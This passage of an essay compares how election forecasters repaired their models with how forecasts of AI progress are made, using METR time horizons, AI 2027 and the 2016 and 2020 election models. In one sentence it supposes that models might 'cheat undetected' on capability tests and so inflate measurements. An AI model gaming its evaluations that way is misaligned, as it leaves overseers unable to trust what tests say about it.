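A forecast of rapid progress could help bring it about by attracting investment, or help prevent it by alarming governments. The evidence is too thin to say which effect is larger. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars because they expect better models to be profitable, but their executives have private test results, so it is hard to tell how much published forecasts affect that spending. OpenAI's pauses in July and September 2026 followed incidents rather than forecasts, and Trump dismissed the warnings.

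### Whether rivalry protects the trend

The best argument for trusting the trends is that no single company controls them. An AI trend tracks the best model from anyone, and several companies are trying to build it. If the leader stops and its closest rival is three months behind, the frontier is delayed by at most three months. In a nomination contest, by contrast, polls and endorsements are used to predict how a particular candidate will do, and that prediction is wrong if the candidate withdraws.

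The record supports this argument. OpenAI stopped training twice in 2026, and the longest time horizon still rose from about five hours in January to about 40 in November. Companies that have fallen behind also have reasons to take risks, such as borrowing heavily for a larger data center.

The argument works only as long as the companies' decisions are independent, as the polling errors in different states were not. Suppose that each of four leading companies has a 20% chance of stopping for a year. If the decisions have nothing to do with one another, the chance that all four stop is

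0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16%

If the same event would stop all the companies, the chance that they all stop is 20%. Several events could do that, including a law, a serious accident, a fall in AI companies' valuations, and an agreement among the companies. They also share a chip supplier and many safety worries. By September 2026 the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown.

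The real figure must lie between those extremes. One company's caution makes it harder for the others to stay cautious, as OpenAI complained, which lowers the chance of a joint halt, while a shared shock raises it. An agreement among American companies would delay the frontier only until the best company outside the agreement caught up, which could take a while if Trump is right that China is far behind. An AI forecaster who draws a single smooth curve assumes that a joint halt has no chance of happening. The 0.16% comes from treating the companies' halts as independent, much as the most confident aggregators of 2016 treated polling errors in different states.

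## Which repairs worked in election forecasting, and whether they carry over

Election forecasters have relied mainly on three repairs. They average many forecasts, shift from fundamentals to polls as the vote nears, and sometimes overrule a model whose result they do not believe. They used all three before 2016, and later elections have tested them again.

### Averaging many forecasts

An average of forecasts never misses by more than the individual forecasts do on average, and it misses by less when the result falls between them, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If one forecast of a candidate's share is 2 points too high and another is 1 point too low, their average is only half a point too high. If they are 2 points and 1 point too high, their average is 1.5 points too high, which is no better than picking one at random.

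The average of two forecasts can beat the better one. If one forecast misses by *a* in one direction and the other misses by a larger amount *b* in the opposite direction, the average misses by half of *b* − *a*. This is less than *a* if *b* is less than three times *a*, so adding a fairly bad forecast can help.

*The PollyVote Forecast for the 2016 American Presidential Election* (2016) explains that PollyVote first averages the forecasts within each method, such as all the regression models, and then averages the results across methods with equal weights. In 2016 it had 18 regression models but only one prediction market that forecast the national vote, so a single average of all the forecasts would have given the market very little weight.

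Graefe and colleagues calculate that from 1992 to 2016 this method missed by an average of 1.1 points over the last 100 days of each campaign. The best single component missed by 1.2 and the polls by 2.6. But PollyVote began publishing only in 2004, so the researchers reconstructed its forecasts for the first three elections afterwards.

In 2016 the combined forecast missed by 1.9 points. Its typical component missed by 2.3, but three of the six components did better than the combination, as did half of the 18 regression models. All six components had equal weight. Three measured whom people expected to win, and people form those expectations partly from polls. A fourth was the polls themselves, so four of the six components relied at least partly on polling.

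PollyVote has since merged those three components into one and added naive forecasts. The table applies a simplified version of the new weights to the 2016 errors, with the 50% rule as the only naive forecast.

| Component | Average error for Clinton in 2016 | Weight in 2016 | Weight after the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | +4.8 points | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| Expert panel | +2.1 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
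| Citizens' expectations | +1.1 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| Polls | +1.5 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Index models, based on ratings of the candidates | +2.6 | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| Regression models | −1.5 | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| 50% rule | −1.1 | none | 1/4 |
| Combined forecast | | +1.8 | +0.9 |

The revision would have halved the error, mostly because the 50% rule pulls every forecast toward an even split. In a landslide, the same pull would make the forecast less accurate.

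*Embrace the differences* (Graefe, 2023) reports that the revised method cut the error by 8% over the five elections from 2004 to 2020. Four of those elections took place before the revision, so they are weak evidence for it. The 2024 election was a fairer test. *The PollyVote Forecast for the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Graefe, 2024) predicted 50.8% for Harris, and she got 49.2%. That error of 1.6 points was twice that of the 50% rule. Graefe had noticed that methods without polls of Harris against Trump were less favorable to her, and warned that the polls might be overestimating her lead. The warning was correct, but the forecast could not be adjusted for it because the method used a fixed average.

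### Weighting the better forecasts more

Giving the most accurate models more weight seems likely to improve a combined forecast. *Improving Predictions Using Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging* (Montgomery, Hollenbach and Ward, 2012) combines six election models in a weighted average. The weights depend on how well each model fitted earlier elections and how much it adds to the others. For each election from 1976 to 2008, the weights were set using only earlier elections. The ensemble missed by 1.5 points on average, compared with 1.8 to 3.2 for the individual models. Its 90% intervals contained eight of the nine results.

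The weights were unstable, though. Ray Fair's model got 48% of the weight for 2004, missed by 4.8 points, and got zero weight for 2008. A plain average of the six models would have missed by 2.2 points in 2004 and 0.4 in 2008, almost the same as the ensemble's 2.1 and 0.5.

In *Limitations of Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging for forecasting social science problems*, Graefe, Küchenhoff and colleagues (2015) reanalyzed and extended the election study and found that the ensemble's error was 33% higher than a simple average's. In *Calibrating ensemble forecasting models with sparse data in the social sciences*, published alongside that paper, Montgomery, Hollenbach and Ward (2015) accept that the standard method suits problems with many past observations and few models. Election forecasting has few past observations and many models.

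Different information seems to matter more than a good record. *Predicting elections* (Graefe, 2018) compared 452 forecasts by political experts with polls and with the average of five fundamentals models over the four elections from 2004 to 2016.

| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Fundamentals | 3.2 points |
| Experts | 1.6 |
| Polls | 1.5 |
| Experts and polls averaged | 1.4 |
| All three averaged | 1.2 |

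The average of experts, polls and fundamentals had an error 24% lower than the experts' and 19% lower than the polls'. Combining experts with polls produced part of that gain, and adding the fundamentals cut the error from 1.4 to 1.2. The fundamentals were twice as inaccurate as the polls, but they helped because they erred in the opposite direction in 2004 and 2016. In 2008 and 2012 all three erred in the same direction, and the combination was no better than the more accurate of experts and polls.

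Averaging works only for forecasts of the same quantity. Election forecasters nearly all predict the two-party vote, but AI forecasters predict different things, such as time horizons, the arrival date of an automated coder or the growth of AI's economic impact. Even when forecasters have answered the same question, they have sometimes all been wrong in the same direction. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters and the specialists both expected AI to reach gold-medal level in mathematics years later than it did, and the average of their two dates would still have been seven and a half years off.

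Averaging two forecasts for the end of 2025 gave a better estimate than either one alone. METR's original seven-month trend, extended from February, gave a horizon of about 2.7 hours. The accelerating curve behind *AI 2027* reached 4 hours at 80% success, which implies roughly 20 hours at 50%. Their geometric mean, the usual average for quantities that grow exponentially, is 7.3 hours. The best model reached about 5 hours, which was proportionally closer to the mean than to either forecast. But this is one case, and both forecasts used METR's data, so a flaw in METR's tasks would have affected them equally.

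### From fundamentals to polls

Fundamentals are available early and do not improve much. Polls are poor in the spring and good by November. A forecaster can use both by weighting each according to how wrong it usually is:

forecast = w × polls + (1 − w) × fundamentals, where w = F² / (F² + P²)

F is the typical error of the fundamentals, and P is the typical error of the polls at that stage of the campaign. Suppose the fundamentals give a candidate 48%, with a typical error of 3 points, and the polls give 52% throughout the campaign.

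| Stage | Typical error of the polls | Weight on the polls | Forecast | Chance of a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 6 points | 20% | 48.8% | 33% |
| September | 3 | 50% | 50.0% | 50% |
| Election eve | 1.5 | 80% | 51.2% | 81% |
| Election eve, allowing for a 2-point error shared by all polls | 2.5 | 59% | 50.4% | 57% |

Neither number changes during the campaign, but the candidate goes from underdog to clear favorite because the forecaster trusts the polls more. The last row shows how much the forecast depends on the error the forecaster assumes will remain in the polls at the end.

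Linzer (2013), in *Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting of Presidential Elections in the States*, applies this logic to every state at once. Each state starts with a forecast from a historical model. State polls then update it, and states with few polls borrow information from the others. The analyst decides how much weight to give the starting forecast. In 2012 Linzer started from Abramowitz's time-for-change model, which gave Obama 52.7% of the vote. Adding one more approval poll lowered that to 52.6% (Votamatic 2012). Linzer's early forecast of 332 electoral votes for Obama was correct.

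*An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election* (Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris, 2020) describes a model built for *The Economist* that uses the fundamentals to forecast opinion on Election Day and lets opinion drift until then. Months before the election, that drift could be large, so the model gives current polls little weight. It also allows for errors shared by polls in similar states. When run on the 2016 polls, it still overestimated Clinton's support in important Midwestern states, but with less certainty than simple poll averages would have given.

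This repair has a mixed record. In 2016, Linzer's fundamentals were very close to the national vote, and shifting to polls made his forecast less accurate. In the 2026 House elections, some simple fundamentals equations were also more accurate than the poll-based forecasts. Moving toward the polls makes sense only to the extent that their errors shrink, and the error that all polls share may not shrink.

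### What would count as a poll of AI

In AI forecasting, compute growth and the long-run trend are the equivalent of fundamentals. The closest equivalent to a poll is a direct test of the newest models, preferably including unreleased ones, on work close to the outcome being forecast. METR's time horizons are one example, and its study inside Anthropic was even closer to a poll.

Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026 show how the weighting could work. In January she predicted a horizon of 24 hours, and her range of 15 to 40 hours implies a typical error of about 0.84 doublings. In February METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours implies an error of about 0.95 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, 12 hours becomes 68 after ten months.

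The formula gives the new measurement 44% of the weight. Averaging on a logarithmic scale then gives a combined forecast of 38 hours. Cotra instead moved to more than 100 hours, and by November the longest measured horizon was about 40. The close match is partly due to luck and hindsight, because a seven-month doubling time would have given 27 hours. But even 27 hours would have been a better revision than one that treated a single uncertain measurement as conclusive.

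AI forecasters lack two things that election forecasters rely on. An election produces a result on a known date, so forecasters can learn how far off polls taken 60 days earlier usually are. AI has no such date, and nobody knows how far off a test usually is in predicting effects on jobs or science three years later. Election forecasters also have hundreds of polls from many firms, while METR measures a few leading models a year. If developers train for similar tests, or if models cheat undetected, these measurements could all be too high, in the way that swing-state polls erred together in 2016.

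### Overruling the model

In August 2016, Abramowitz's model gave Trump 51.4% of the two-party vote and a 66% chance of winning, based on Obama's net approval of +6, economic growth of 1.2% and the Democrats' bid for a third consecutive term. Abramowitz published the forecast but advised readers not to believe it, writing in Sabato's Crystal Ball that Clinton was probably a strong favorite.

He pointed out that the model assumes that both parties nominate mainstream candidates who can unite them, and that the two campaigns are about equally good. Trump seemed to violate both assumptions. His net favorability in Gallup's polls was −31, against −17 for Clinton, and he trailed her by about 8 points in polls at the time.

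Clinton won the popular vote, so Abramowitz was right to doubt his model on that point, though she lost the presidency. We can't measure how much his judgment improved on the model, because he published no vote share or probability of his own. Trump finished 2.5 points below the model's forecast, close to its average error of 2.2 points since 1988, so ordinary error could explain the gap without any penalty for being an unusual candidate.

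In 2020 Abramowitz dropped economic growth and time in office from his model and kept only approval. The new equation missed by 13 electoral votes. The old model's coefficients, as he described them in 2016, were about 0.1 points of the vote for each point of net approval, 0.5 for each point of growth, and 4 for a party seeking a second term instead of a third. With growth near −32%, they give Trump about 34% of the vote, compared with the 47.8% he got.

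After that election, Abramowitz wrote in Sabato's Crystal Ball that forecasters should consider modifying or abandoning a model when its prediction is "clearly out of line with reality". But before an election, forecasters can compare a prediction only with polls and other people's forecasts. A forecaster who discards every prediction more than 2 points from the polls will always publish one within 2 points of them, and readers may take the agreement as independent confirmation.

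In the 2026 midterms, Seth Masket's House forecast and Abramowitz's Senate equation both came within about a seat of the result, although Masket had been embarrassed by his number and Abramowitz had told readers not to trust his equation.

### A rule for both years

Forecasters can limit this problem by choosing a rule before the forecast appears, because they then cannot apply it only to unwelcome results. Two simple rules, used together, would have worked in both 2016 and 2020.

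1. If a predictor falls outside a limit set in advance, use the limit instead. James Campbell's floor of −3% on growth, which he adopted before 2020, is an example.
2. Always average the model equally with the polls, whether or not they agree.

In 2016 no predictor was extreme, so only the second rule mattered. The model's forecast for Clinton was 48.6%, and the polls around the conventions had her about 5 points ahead, which implies 52.5%. The average of the two, 50.6%, was half a point too low. In 2020 Campbell's limit would have raised the old model's forecast for Trump from 34% to about 48.4%. The summer polls had him about 8 points behind, which implies 46%. The average of the two, 47.2%, was 0.6 points too low.

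These rules look good partly because they were chosen here with both results known, but the limit and the equal weights existed before the elections they would have helped forecast. Unlike Abramowitz's general advice, the limit depends on the inputs, not on whether the output is surprising. It would not have changed his 2026 Senate equation, because neither the number of seats nor the polling lead was outside the range of past experience.

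The same distinction applies to AI forecasts. A curve that reaches an infinite time horizon on a fixed date is suspect because it assumes that every doubling will take 10% less time than the last. Sounding too fast is not enough reason to reject a forecast. Someone who rejected implausible results in 2022 would probably have rejected a correct forecast of gold-medal mathematics by 2025.

Changing a threshold can also be an override. Daniel Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At a steady four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. He may have been right to make it, but if he had said beforehand what a model would have to do to change his mind, readers could tell how much of the new date came from evidence about AI and how much from a new opinion about the threshold.

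### Panels of experts

Experts might know things that a trend line leaves out, so Graefe tested whether political scientists could tell which way the polls were wrong. In 62% of cases, their forecasts differed from the polling average in the right direction. But many went too far, and 56% of all the forecasts were further from the result than the polls were. In 2004 and 2016, the experts thought the polls underestimated the Democrat, while the fundamentals models correctly implied that the polls overestimated the Democrat.

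Graefe recommends starting with what usually happens in similar cases and making modest adjustments. A panel forecasting AI could do this by showing its members the current trend and its past errors, then asking how far they would depart from the trend and why. The organizers could later check whether those departures had made the forecasts more accurate.

That requires questions whose answers will be known soon enough to learn from. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's questions are about 2030 and beyond, where expert opinion matters most but nobody can yet tell which experts are good. In the 2022 tournament, specialists did better than the superforecasters on the AI questions that had come due, which suggests that specialists add something. But there were only four such questions, and three were about benchmark scores, so a specialist who simply expected faster progress would have done better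 on all of them.

### Forecasts with conditions

Conditional forecasts make it possible to tell whether a forecast failed because its inputs were wrong or because its equation was. In 2016 Fair's forecast for Clinton was 45.0% in late April and 44.0% in late October, after he had updated the economic figures. She got 51.1%. The newer inputs moved the forecast further from the result, so the 7.1-point miss came mostly from the equation.

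Forecasters of AI can do the same by publishing one forecast for fast growth in compute and another for slow growth, along with the chance of each. Suppose that a model has a 90% chance of reaching a one-month time horizon by a given date if compute keeps its pace, and a 50% chance if growth halves. If the chance of halving is 25%, the overall forecast is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 80%

When the date arrives, the forecaster can see which condition held and score that forecast. Whitfill and colleagues published similar forecasts in 2025, with one set of dates for a continuing trend and another for OpenAI's projected slowdown. But companies rarely disclose the compute behind their newest models, so AI forecasters may never learn which condition held, whereas election forecasters learn the true economic growth rate within a few months.

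Conditions about policy have a different weakness because they can be too vague to test. In November 2026 the *AI 2027* group expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed down. OpenAI had already paused its largest training runs twice that year, and the group was arguing for limits. If 2027 ends without such AI, almost any delay could count as a deliberate slowdown. A usable condition would say how many companies must pause and for how long, for example two of the three leading developers for at least three months.

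### Deciding in advance what would count as a break

New models appear every few months, so AI forecasters get feedback on short-range predictions sooner than election modelers, who wait four years for it. Ryan Greenblatt and the *AI 2027* group, for example, learned within a year that the fast progress they had thought possible for 2025 had not happened.

Forecasting well over a few months is weak evidence of forecasting well over several years, though. After a year, no measurement could have distinguished the curve with a steady four-month doubling time from the accelerating one, and only the results after 21 months fit the steady curve better.

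A forecaster can work out beforehand how long such a test takes. If the expected doubling time is four months and a single measurement has a typical error of about one doubling, as with Claude Opus 4.6, the forecaster might sensibly declare a break only when the best model is two doublings from the line, at less than a quarter or more than four times the expected horizon. Chance alone would put a single measurement that far below the line about 2% of the time.

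| What happens | Distance from the line | Time until the rule declares a break |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stops completely | Grows by 3 doublings a year | 8 months |
| The pace halves | Grows by 1.5 doublings a year | 16 months |
| The pace doubles | Grows by 3 doublings a year | 8 months |
| Companies start releasing models six months late | 1.5 doublings, then constant | Never |

A stricter threshold would give fewer false alarms but slower warnings. More measurements of each generation of models would speed up the test only if the measurements' errors were independent.

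The rule also needs a fixed measure. METR changed its tasks in January and November 2026, and both changes moved the estimates. A forecaster should name the version of the test and say what will happen to the forecast if the test changes. Milestones also need precise definitions. OpenAI set a date for an automated research intern and met it in September 2026, but the phrase "well-defined research tasks" left room for argument about what it had achieved. Stating a success rate, task length and amount of human help would have made the milestone less ambiguous.

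This is worth trying in the dispute over whether the scores of Anthropic's models show a lasting acceleration or a single jump followed by somewhat slower progress. Supporters of each reading could publish the scores they expect from the next two models before Anthropic releases them. The two predicted rates of progress differ by less than a quarter, so the first new model may not settle the question, but neither side could then redraw its curve to fit the result.
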